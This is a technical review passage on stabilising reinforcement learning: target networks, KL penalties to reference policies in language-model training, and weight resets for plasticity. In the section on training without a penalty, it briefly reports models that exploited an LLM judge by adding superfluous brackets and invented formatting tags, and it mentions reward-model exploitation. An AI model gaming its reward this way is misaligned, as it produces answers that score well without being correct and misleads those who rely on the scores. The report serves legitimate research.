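In the two-state example, where the estimates of A and B are w and 2w, w grew from 10 to about 22,000 in a hundred updates. If a target network instead holds B's estimate at 20 for those hundred updates, the target for A stays at 18, w settles there, and the error disappears.

But the next copy raises the target to 32.4, so w still grows by a factor of 1.8 per copy. After 1,000 updates and ten copies, w is about 3,600, although the true value is zero. The target network slows the divergence, giving the agent time to collect data that would correct B, but does not remove the cause.

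The delay can also cause divergence that wouldn't occur without a target network. Suppose B's estimate is −2w instead of 2w. When w is 10, the target for A is −18, so the first update lowers w. Without a target network, this also brings the target closer to zero, and w shrinks by 28% per update. A target network interrupts this helpful feedback from estimates to targets. If the interruption is long enough, w nearly reaches −18, the next copy sets the target to about +32, and w swings back and forth by growing amounts. In this example, w still converges with a copy every 10 updates but diverges with a copy every 20.

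Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, analyses this problem for estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. As K grows, the estimates come closer to fitting the frozen targets completely before the next copy. Lee proves that if this complete fitting passes a worst-case stability test and the learning rate is small enough, learning converges to the correct solution for those features at every sufficiently long interval. The same holds for soft updates with a small enough positive τ. If complete fitting fails the test but ordinary Q-learning passes it, short intervals are safer. Intermediate intervals can fail even when complete fitting and ordinary Q-learning both pass.

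### How often to copy

Waiting between copies slows learning even when there is no risk of divergence. With one-step targets and a table of separate values, the effect of a reward moves back by one state per copy. It reaches a state ten steps before the rewarded transition only after ten copies, or 10,000 updates if K is 1,000. A network can spread the effect faster by generalising, but the target network still delays it.

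Lee gives an exact rate for a table without sampling noise, where every entry moves towards its target at each update. Over an interval of K updates, the worst-case error shrinks by a factor of

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᴷ

In this setting, a target network only slows learning. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the error halves in about 690 updates if the agent copies to the target network after every update, about 1,060 if it copies every 10 updates, and about 6,900 if it copies every 100.

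Noise changes the answer. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, studied tables whose updates use randomly sampled rewards and next states. They treat each interval as an attempt to estimate the average target for every state and action. The expected error at the next copy satisfies

next error ≤ γ × current error + C/√K

where C depends mainly on the noise, on how rarely the agent tries some actions and on the current error. The first term is the progress that a perfect fit would bring. The second is the sampling error left after K updates, and quadrupling K halves it.

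If C stays roughly constant, the bound levels off at C/√K divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a sampling error of 0.1 per interval can leave a total error of 1. A short interval therefore allows frequent copies and fast early progress, but the error can stall at a high level. A longer interval reduces that level but takes more updates to reach it. Even with perfect fits, cutting the error to 1% of its starting value takes 44 copies at γ = 0.9, which is 44,000 updates if K is 1,000 and 4.4 million if K is 100,000.

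Learning can fail when the interval between target copies is very short, because the agent overestimates values. Weissmann and colleagues tested Q-learning on a four-by-four grid with a region that pays either −2.1 or 2.0 at random. The region's average reward is slightly worse than that of the ordinary squares, but a few lucky draws make the agent overestimate its value and spread that estimate to neighbouring squares. A longer interval averages more draws before the next copy. At γ = 0.9, errors levelled off at large values with intervals of 1,000 and 10,000 updates, and only an interval of 100,000 reduced the error to about 0.1. At γ = 0.95, where errors fade more slowly, the error remained large throughout with an interval of 1,000.

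### Lengthening the interval during training

The same bound implies that the interval between target updates should grow as the error shrinks. At γ = 0.9, a perfect fit would remove a tenth of the current error. If that error is 100, the fit would remove 10, so a sampling error of 1 matters little. Once the error has fallen to 1, a perfect fit would remove only 0.1, which is less than the same sampling error. Early intervals can therefore be short and their fits rough, but later intervals need more samples.

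Weissmann and colleagues prove that the interval between copies should grow roughly in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n is the number of copies so far. At γ = 0.9, each interval is about 7% longer than the last, so it doubles about every ten copies. At γ = 0.99, doubling takes about 103 copies. This schedule requires fewer samples than the best fixed interval, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

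That theoretical gain is modest, but the effect in their experiments was larger. On the grid at γ = 0.9, growing intervals gave the lowest final errors. With a DQN agent learning to land a simulated spacecraft, they helped when the starting interval was short and did no harm when it was long. At γ = 0.95, however, growing intervals could still leave a substantial error when the initial interval was 1,000.

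The proof assumes values stored in a table, bounded reward noise and a minimum probability of trying every action in every state. It also assumes a learning rate that falls within each interval and restarts at the next copy. The spacecraft agent used a similar schedule with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. A long interval can average away the noise only because the learning rate falls, so the result may not carry over to a standard agent with Adam and a constant rate.

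A growing interval also suits a task that stays the same. If the environment changes late in training, the delay is longest when the agent needs new targets quickly. Weissmann and colleagues suggest copying as soon as the fit reaches a chosen accuracy, which might shorten some of these delays, but they have tried it only on the grid.

### Updating only where the two networks agree

Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the delayed targets but change which transitions the agent learns from. For each transition they compute two errors. The delayed error is the target network's target minus the current estimate, and the online error is the same quantity with a target from the online network. The alignment score is 1 if both errors have the same sign and the online error is at least as large. Otherwise it is

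score = |online error| / (|online error| + |online error − delayed error|)

Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. The target network puts the next state at 6, which gives a target of 6.4 and a delayed error of 1.4. The score then depends on the online network's estimate of the next state:

| Online estimate of next state | Online target | Online error | Case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
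| 6 | 6.4 | 1.4 | Perfect alignment | 1 |
| 8 | 8.2 | 3.2 | Undershoot: the delayed step is smaller | 1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Overshoot: the delayed step is larger | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4.6 | −0.4 | Misalignment: opposite directions | 0.18 |

In the third row, the calculation is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9). The undershoot keeps a full score because the newer estimate supports the entire delayed step.

Oddly, the score is lowest when the online error is zero, and stronger disagreement in the opposite direction raises it back towards 0.5. If the online estimate of the next state were −6, for example, the online error would be −9.4 and the score would rise to 0.47, even though the disagreement would be far worse.

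In the main experiments, the agent draws twice as many transitions as it needs, keeps the highest-scoring half, and trains on it using the usual delayed targets. Rejected transitions go back into the buffer. After a hard copy, the two networks are identical, so every transition scores 1 again.

The method relies on the online network as a preview of the next target network. To check this, Pleiss and colleagues recorded DQN's weights every 40 steps between copies on four small Atari-like games. In 97.8% of the snapshots, the online weights were closer to the next copy than the current target weights were, and their distance from it was 32.4% smaller on average. Part of this is inevitable, because the online network becomes the next copy at the end of the interval. Distance between weights is also only a rough guide to the difference between value estimates.

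On Atari-10, a set of ten games chosen to approximate the median score on the full suite, the method raised the peak score by a median of 38.18% over Double DQN. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 99%, and each game was run only once. Peak scores rose in eight of the ten games, and training took about 3% longer. Doubling the batch size without selecting transitions gave results similar to the baseline, so the gain does not come from the extra data alone. With SAC on six simulated bodies, the method raised average performance over training by 10%.

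It is less clear that the gain comes from avoiding out-of-date targets. On the four small games, making the copy interval ten times longer lowered DQN's average performance over training by 22.6% and the new method's by only about 2%, as that explanation predicts. But with an interval ten times shorter than normal, the new method still beat DQN by 40%, compared with 44% at the normal interval. If out-of-date targets were the main problem, the shorter interval should have removed most of this advantage.

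Another possible cause is that transitions that end an episode almost always score 1, because their targets come entirely from real rewards and contain no estimate of a next state. The method therefore trains on them more often. Pleiss and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

### Doing without a target network

A target network also doubles the memory needed for value networks, which gives researchers a second reason to remove it, but something else then has to stabilise training. *Memory Merge DQN* (Ly, Dazeley and colleagues, 2026) describes PQN, a Q-learning method without a target network or replay buffer that relies on layer normalisation and many parallel copies of the environment. The streaming agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) go further and learn from one transition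 at a time. StreamAC, which learns this way, also depends heavily on layer normalisation.

Another option is to limit the effect of individual errors. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (Kobayashi, 2026) derives a learning rule whose gradient vanishes when the difference between target and estimate is very large. Learning with this rule was stable on simulated bodies even with weakened target networks. The rule treats large errors as probable noise, but a real change in the rewards also produces large errors, so the rule could also slow adaptation.

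Target networks have proved hard to replace completely. *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) cites two methods designed to work without one. The first replaces the maximum in the target with a smoother function, and the second adds batch normalisation to the critic. Later researchers got better results with both methods by putting the target network back.

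Vincent and colleagues compared agents with and without a target network on 15 Atari games, with five runs per game and layer normalisation in every agent. Removing the target network lowered average performance over training by 10%, and the gap stayed about the same throughout. An agent without a target network has the most recent targets possible, so it should have learned faster if out-of-date targets were the main limit on learning in these games.

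Their own method freezes only a copy of the network's last layer and shares all the earlier layers with the online network. This recovers part of the lost performance with almost no extra memory. They then add more output layers and train them as a chain, in which each layer's estimates provide the targets for the next. Information about a reward can then pass back through several states between updates of the frozen copy. With nine trained output layers, the agent did 6% better than the standard agent with a full target network. With 49, it did slightly worse than with nine, perhaps because the shared layers could not support so many outputs.

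Ly and colleagues keep a full target network but build it from several recent copies. They average each weight over the copies, giving more influence to copies in which that weight affects the value estimates more strongly, with a small bias towards the newest copy. After 10 million steps per Atari game, their agent came first in more games than any alternative. It used layer normalisation while the plain DQN baseline did not, so DQN with layer normalisation is the fairer comparison.

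### Slower learning or lasting damage

These experiments show that a long delay can slow learning while it is in use, but not that it damages the network, since the slowdown may end when the experimenter shortens the delay.

A probe task could separate the two because it supplies its own targets and doesn't use the target network. An experimenter could train agents with different copy intervals, probe them all at the same point and attribute any difference to their weights. The target-network studies above measured scores, value errors or convergence instead. Lyle and colleagues probed DQN agents on image-based tasks in 2023, but with a target network updated every 10,000 steps. They chose that interval because shorter ones gave poor value estimates in the hardest environment, which is evidence about stability.

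The theory cannot settle the question either, because it covers tables and linear estimates, which cannot lose plasticity. Each entry in a table is as easy to change after a million updates as after one. Lee's linear estimates also stay as easy to change, since their gradients depend on fixed features and not on the current weights.

A hard copy could plausibly damage a neural network because it changes many targets at once. Relabelling does something similar in the reshuffled-label test, where the sudden change destabilised Adam. Ly and colleagues cite earlier work that links hard copying to dormant units and to agents that respond poorly to later experience. However, they themselves compare only game scores and value estimates, so the better scores may be unrelated to plasticity.

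A target network might also protect plasticity by making the targets change more slowly, but researchers disagree about how much moving targets matter. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that dormant units also appear in agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, which suggests that changing targets do more harm than changing inputs. It also reports the opposing view of Elsayed and Mahmood, who connect changing targets with forgetting because a network can in theory adjust to new labels by changing only its output layer. The reshuffled-label results count against that view, since networks lose plasticity even though the images stay the same.

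Chen and colleagues treat feedback through the targets and gradual loss of plasticity as separate problems that can interact, and propose a remedy for each. If they are right, a target network could keep value estimates under control while the online network still loses plasticity for other reasons.

Comparing hard and soft updates would help isolate the effect of jumps in the targets. A hard copy every 400 updates and soft averaging with τ = 0.005 both give target weights with an average age of about 200 updates, but only the hard copy changes the targets abruptly. If these jumps damage the network, the agent with hard copies should do worse on the probe.

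## Penalties for leaving a reference policy in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a frozen copy of the policy, called the reference policy, instead of a target network. A KL penalty discourages the trained policy from moving away from this reference, which helps keep training stable and protects older abilities. The penalty also changes the training objective, so it can limit learning even when the network is able to learn.

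### Training with an automatic checker

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt and whose action is the response, written one token at a time. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an answer checker, a set of rules, or executable tests. In the simplest case, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes responses with positive scores more likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero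 and the model learns nothing from that group.

GRPO has no critic, so value estimates cannot diverge as they did in the two-state example, but training can still fail. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They describe entropy collapse, where the model concentrates its probability on a narrow set of responses early in training. GRPO compares the model's responses with one another, so it provides little training signal when they are too similar. When the researchers extended their first run, scores on programming problems also fell sharply.

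### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight b, the model maximises

average reward − b × KL(current policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence here is the reverse divergence, the average of log(current probability / reference probability) over responses sampled from the current policy. The forward divergence is the average of log(reference probability / current probability) over responses sampled from the reference policy. If the reference is correct 10% of the time and the current policy 50%, and responses are classified only as correct or incorrect, the reverse divergence is 0.51 and the forward divergence is 0.37.

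The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty was needed because a policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward model. A reliable checker removes much of that danger, but the penalty can still prevent instability. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) needed a small penalty to stop training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

Computing the divergence exactly takes a lot of memory, so most implementations estimate it from the sampled tokens. Zhang and Ba point out that GRPO's usual estimator gives the correct value of the reverse divergence on average, but its gradient is that of the forward divergence. A penalty that looks like a reverse penalty in the code can therefore have the effect of a forward penalty in training.

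### The success rate that the objective favours

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how much success each penalty gives up. Let q be the reference policy's success rate on a prompt and z the current policy's. Changing the relative probabilities among the correct responses, or among the wrong ones, increases the penalty without earning any reward. The best policy therefore keeps those proportions and changes only z. With the reverse penalty, the objective becomes

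z − b × [z log(z/q) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − q))]

Its derivative is zero when

1 − b × [logit(z) − logit(q)] = 0

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds of success. The optimal success rate is therefore

z = sigmoid(logit(q) + 1/b)

where the sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability. The best policy under the reverse penalty multiplies the reference's odds of success by e^(1/b). The same steps for the forward penalty give a quadratic equation with the solution

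z = [1 − b + √((1 − b)² + 4bq)] / 2

For a reference that succeeds 10% of the time, the optimal success rates are:

| Penalty weight b | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91.1% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 99.1% |

At b = 1, going from 10% to 100% success would raise the reward by 0.9 but the reverse penalty by 2.3, so the objective is highest for a policy that is still wrong three times out of four. With small weights, the forward penalty is more restrictive, because it becomes very large if the policy almost stops giving responses that the reference gives, including wrong ones.

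This limit comes from the objective, not from a loss of the network's ability to learn. A policy settles at 23% because any further gain in reward would be smaller than the added penalty. Its weights may be as trainable as ever, and if the experimenter removes the penalty, further training will raise the success rate again. Language models can also lose plasticity in the strict sense, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found, but these formulas do not describe that loss. The "plasticity" in the title of the paper that derives them means the room that a penalty leaves for new learning.

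The formulas assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training reaches the optimum. They do not show how long that takes.

### Penalising only changes among correct responses

The same paper splits the forward penalty into three parts:

KL(success rates) + q × KL(correct responses) + (1 − q) × KL(wrong responses)

The success-rate part compares how often the two policies are correct. The other parts compare how the policies distribute probability among correct responses and among wrong ones. Only the success-rate part creates the ceiling. The wrong-response part preserves mistakes, which has no benefit.

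For example, suppose a prompt has two correct responses, A and B, and the reference gives A with probability 6% and B with probability 4%. A new policy that gives A 54% of the time and B 36% raises the success rate from 10% to 90% while keeping the 6:4 ratio. If it also keeps the proportions among wrong responses, its full forward penalty is 1.76, all of which comes from the change in success rate. A policy that gives A 81% of the time and B 9% is equally successful, but B's share of correct responses falls from 40% to 10%, and the forward divergence between the reference's and the policy's distributions over correct responses is 0.31.

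CoKL (Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization), the paper's remedy, penalises only that last kind of change. In the example, its penalty for the move to 54% and 36% is zero. For any weight b, its optimum is a success rate of 100%, with the correct responses in the same proportions as under the reference policy.

To estimate the CoKL gradient, the algorithm samples responses from both policies and keeps the correct ones. It then makes the reference's correct responses more likely and the current policy's less likely. The two effects cancel when the policies divide their probability among correct responses in the same way. If the current policy gives no correct response in a group, only the push towards the reference's correct responses remains, which helps the model recover a skill it is losing. Such groups made up 16% of the total with the smallest model tested and 3% with the largest.

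*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the penalty only to tokens whose GRPO-style score is exactly zero. The reward does not push those tokens either way, so the penalty does not oppose it directly. The method also trains the model to imitate its original answers to general prompts.

### Mathematics followed by chat

The CoKL team tested how well each penalty protects an old skill while a model learns a new one. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics for 200 steps, then on chat for 600 steps, or 800 for the smallest model. During chat training, they computed the penalties only on a store of up to 512 mathematics prompts, so the ceiling formulas do not apply to chat. The penalties can affect chat only through the weights that the two tasks share.

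The table gives average accuracy (in percent) on three mathematics tests and the chat score from a learned reward model. "Correct-only replay" trains the model to repeat the reference's correct mathematics responses, without CoKL's correction for the current policy.

| | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
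| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse penalty | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward penalty | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct-only replay | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model showed the expected conflict between learning chat and retaining mathematics. Without a penalty, it learned chat well but forgot nearly all its mathematics. Both full penalties preserved much of the mathematics but lowered the chat score. CoKL preserved about as much mathematics and matched the chat score of the model trained without a penalty.

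The larger models do not fit this pattern. The full reverse penalty did not slow chat learning in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and neither did the full forward penalty in the 4-billion-parameter one. The reverse penalty also failed to protect the largest model's mathematics accuracy, which fell to 23.6%, compared with 56.0% with no penalty. The team tuned every penalty weight on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the reverse weight may not have suited the larger one.

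CoKL's advantage also shrinks with model size. Its chat score was 5.1 points above correct-only replay on the smallest model, 1.4 on the middle one and 0.2 on the largest, with nearly equal mathematics scores. The larger models forgot less even without a penalty, so any method had less forgetting to prevent. The chat score comes from a reward model and is only an approximation. Another language model, asked to compare pairs of responses, agreed with the reward model on about 75% of the pairs it did not rate as ties.

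A further test supports the idea that constraining the success rate is what interferes with new learning. The team added a term to CoKL that pushed the model's success rate on mathematics back up whenever it fell below the reference policy's. Retention of mathematics hardly changed, but chat scores fell at all three model sizes, most clearly at the smallest.

### Replacing the reference in long runs

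The longer training lasts, the more a fixed reference hinders it. In their NVIDIA run, Liu and colleagues observed that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy changes less and less. They therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's stored averages. Immediately afterwards the two policies are identical, so the penalty restarts from zero.

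The researchers reset the reference policy several times over eight successive runs, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. A reset after the first run reversed the drop in programming scores, and the model kept improving. By the end it had gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format.

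Between runs, Liu and colleagues reset the reference, added training data, changed the reward and sampled more responses per prompt. Resetting the optimiser could also have helped, since Adam's stored averages destabilised training when Lyle and colleagues reshuffled image labels. The run shows that these changes together can keep a model improving, but not how much the new references contributed.

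The penalty weight was only 0.0001, and at that weight both formulas give a ceiling of almost 100%. If the penalty did hold the policy back, it must have done so by affecting the training process rather than by moving the objective's optimum. One possible cause is GRPO's estimator, which includes the reference's probability for a token divided by the current policy's. If the policy samples a token that is 1,000 times more likely under the reference, the estimate for that token is 992, whereas the log ratio is only 6.9. A few such tokens could make the penalty spike.

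Replacing the reference after each round also raises the highest success rate that training can reach. With a reverse penalty of weight 1, each round can multiply the odds of success by e, about 2.72. If each round reaches its optimum, a success rate of 10% rises to 23% after one round, then to 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to prefer this to one long run with a weak penalty. They construct a problem where the base model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, yet basic policy-gradient training takes exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward. Early in training, the probability of the best response becomes tiny even though the average reward keeps rising, and the gradient towards that response then almost vanishes.

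A simple case shows how this can begin. Suppose three responses earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them with probabilities of one sixth, two thirds and one sixth. The second response is above average and much more common than the best one, so the update strengthens it more. The average reward rises, but the probability of the best response falls. This can happen only when the reward gives partial credit, such as a score for the share of programming tests passed. With a strict right-or-wrong reward on one prompt, the average reward is the success rate, so the probability of a correct response cannot fall while the average reward rises.

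A fixed penalty does not prevent the collapse in Huang and colleagues' problem. The penalty must be weak for the policy to approach the maximum reward, but a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare. Replacing the reference allows a strong penalty in every round, so each round stays short and easy, and the gains accumulate across rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps then grows only as a power of the required accuracy. Their proof covers policies built on fixed features, which cannot lose plasticity as a full network can.

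### Moving references

A reference can also move gradually, like a target network with soft updates. Zhang and Ba replaced GRPO's fixed reference with a running average of the policy's weights. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose from 31.2% to 34.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model answering questions with a search engine. A more precise estimate of the penalty raised the search-engine accuracy further, to about 42%, so the method of computing the penalty can matter more than the choice of reference.

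Zhang and Ba also derive a stability condition. With learning rate α, penalty weight b and averaging coefficient η, the gap between the policy and its moving reference stays bounded only if

α × b × λ < 1 + η

where λ measures how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its most sensitive combination of weights. If the product is too large, each correction overshoots the reference by more than the last. A penalty meant to stabilise training can therefore destabilise it if the weight or the learning rate is too high.

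The quality of a new reference also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) stabilises training with samples from an anchor policy, and resetting that anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher scores than never resetting it. The method also improved a model whose performance had already degraded, but the final score was markedly higher when training started from the model's best checkpoint. Waiting for a collapse before replacing the reference may therefore lose some of the benefit.

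*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a penalty for leaving a periodically refreshed reference policy. The reward favours short reasoning, and a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The penalty slows that change, while refreshing the reference lets responses keep getting shorter.

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

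If resets only relieve the penalty, lowering its weight should work as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that k rounds of resets with weight b, each trained to its optimum, lead to the same policy as one optimal run with weight b/k and the original reference. In the example above, ten rounds at b = 1 and one run at b = 0.1 both lead to 99.96%.

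Their experiments nevertheless favoured resets. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model, then judged the summaries with a separate "gold" model that stood in for human preferences. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
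| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty weight worked as well as the resets. Ackermann and colleagues also tried reducing the weight each round, dividing it by two in the second round, three in the third and so on. This worked better than a fixed weight but not as well as the resets.

At the point where theory predicted equal results, the learned reward model gave both methods similar scores, but the gold model scored the policy with resets much higher, so that policy's high reward was more genuine. Ackermann and colleagues think that training for a long time before each reset moves the policy to a region where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. The next round then starts from that region, whereas a weakening penalty does not keep the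 policy there.

This explanation depends on a reward model that can be wrong, so the result may not hold with a reliable checker. The result was also less consistent on a second task, following general instructions. Resets did slightly better than an ordinary penalty with a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% against 16.9%) but worse with a 3-billion-parameter one (49.2% against 52.8%).

### Training without a penalty

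Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. The argument for dropping it is that a reliable checker leaves little for the policy to exploit, and that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning.

Their own tests on school mathematics problems show when this argument holds. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models with either a rule-based checker or a small language model as the judge, and measured true accuracy on held-out problems:

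| | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the rule-based checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and the larger model's by almost nothing. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. Models trained this way learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags.

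The eight-point loss is larger than the ceiling formulas imply. At the penalty weight used, 0.05, even the forward formula allows success to rise from the base model's 3% to about 95%. The researchers had not tuned that weight for this task. The loss probably reflects slower progress within a limited number of updates, so a weaker penalty or longer training might reduce it.

Liu and colleagues reply that the case for dropping the penalty mostly applies to base models that have had no supervised training in reasoning. Their starting model could already reason coherently, so staying fairly close to it was useful. In their comparison, the variety of the model's responses collapsed early without a penalty, and a penalty weight of 0.0001 reduced the problem. Loosening GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise the probability of an unlikely token also reduced it, so a penalty is not the only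 way to preserve variety, though they used both methods.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports keeping at least a tiny penalty. In its theoretical model, a policy trained without a penalty ends up using only the valid strategies it was most likely to use at the start.

Losing the other strategies can make later learning harder. If a model solves a new problem 10% of the time, a group of eight responses contains a correct one 57% of the time. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, less than 1% of groups contain a correct response, and the model learns nothing from nearly all of them. Removing a penalty would not bring the lost responses back, so this problem can persist after the training that caused it. The network may still be plastic, however. Training it directly on correct responses would test this, because it would no longer have to find them by chance.

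## Resetting weights to restore plasticity

Replacing a reference policy removes a limit on learning but does not change the network's weights. If the weights themselves have become hard to train, a more drastic remedy is to reset some or all of them to freshly initialised values. A reset restores plasticity but disrupts what the agent can already do, which is the opposite trade-off from stabilisers that keep training under control but may reduce plasticity.

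Papers on resets often use "stability" in a third sense, to mean that the agent's returns do not suddenly drop during training. We call this "steady performance" here to distinguish it from training stability and retention.

### The primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) popularized periodic resets. It defines the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. A replay buffer contributes to this bias because the earliest transitions are available for the longest time. If an agent keeps every transition and samples uniformly for a million steps, it uses a transition from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

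To show how severe the effect can be, the team let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions on a task where a four-legged body has to run, updated the agent 100,000 times on those transitions, and then resumed normal training. Nearly a million steps later, the agent had still not recovered. Hussing and colleagues trained SAC agents in a similar way and saw their value estimates diverge, so some of the damage may come from instability rather than overfitting.

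In a second experiment, a SAC agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. A freshly initialised agent was then given the first agent's replay buffer, and its returns quickly approached the best achievable level. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could not learn from it.

### Periodic resets and the replay buffer

The remedy follows from that result: reinitialise the networks at regular intervals and keep the buffer. For SAC, Nikishin and colleagues reset every network each 200,000 steps. For agents that learn from images, they reset only the last layers, since the earlier ones hold visual features that may be slow to relearn. The table gives interquartile means, using the best update-to-data ratio and target length for each version:

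| Agent | Test suite | No resets | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | DeepMind Control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | DeepMind Control, from images | 569 | 762 |
| SPR | 26 Atari games, 100,000 steps each | 0.38 | 0.48 |

An Atari score of 1 equals human performance. Resets helped more at higher update-to-data ratios, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance.

Recovery is fast because a reset erases the agent's behaviour but keeps its data. The new network starts with hundreds of thousands of transitions in its buffer, many of them collected by a competent policy, whereas the original started with almost none. At 32 updates per step, it also gets 96,000 updates in its first 3,000 steps. On a running task that SAC had already mastered, the agent regained its old level within a few thousand steps. Periodically emptying the buffer made performance much worse.

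Resets can also help when training has become unstable. On one task, DrQ's value estimates diverged and did not recover after hundreds of thousands more steps. A reset discards the diverged weights, and the critic may then find a stable solution when it trains again. But a reset does not remove the cause of the divergence. In tests by Surdej and colleagues, unconstrained rational activations kept exploding on MetaWorld despite resets.

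### Where the drop is unacceptable

Immediately after a full reset, the policy is untrained and its actions are close to random. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), an agent learning to run with a humanoid body fell back to its initial performance after each reset. In a simulator this wastes some episodes, but on a physical robot, near-random motor commands could break the machine or injure someone. Kim and colleagues say such drops also rule out full resets in autonomous vehicles.

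They measured the danger in Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each visit to a hazard adds to a cost. Their baseline was a version of SAC with a second critic that predicts this cost. Plain resets raised the baseline's returns slightly but sharply increased its cost during training. The cost rose because each reset also erased what the second critic had learned about hazards.

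A full reset is also a poor choice when the agent has no buffer to relearn from, or when the weights hold knowledge that is hard to replace, as in a pretrained language model. To reduce the drop in performance, Nikishin and colleagues suggested training on the buffer for a while before acting again, or mixing actions from the old and new policies. AltNet uses a version of the first idea, and reset ensembles use a version of the second. Other methods avoid discarding the whole policy.

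### Plasticity injection

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, add fresh weights without changing the network's output at that moment. They split the network into an encoder (the early layers) and a head (the last layers). They then freeze the old head and create two identical new heads with random weights, one trainable and one frozen. The output becomes

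old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − copy of new head (frozen)

Suppose the old head estimates a value of 7.2 and both new heads output 0.3. The combined estimate is 7.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 7.2. If training later raises the trainable head's output to 1.1, the estimate becomes 7.2 + 1.1 − 0.3 = 8.0. The fresh weights only have to learn a correction to the old estimate, so the agent does not have to relearn its policy.

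The test of injection used Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with three seeds and 200 million frames per game. One injection after 50 million frames gave an aggregate score about 20% higher than the alternatives, which included resets, widening the network, and shrinking and perturbing the weights. None of these differed significantly from the unmodified agent. Widening also adds parameters, so its failure to improve the score suggests that the benefit of injection did not come only from the extra parameters.

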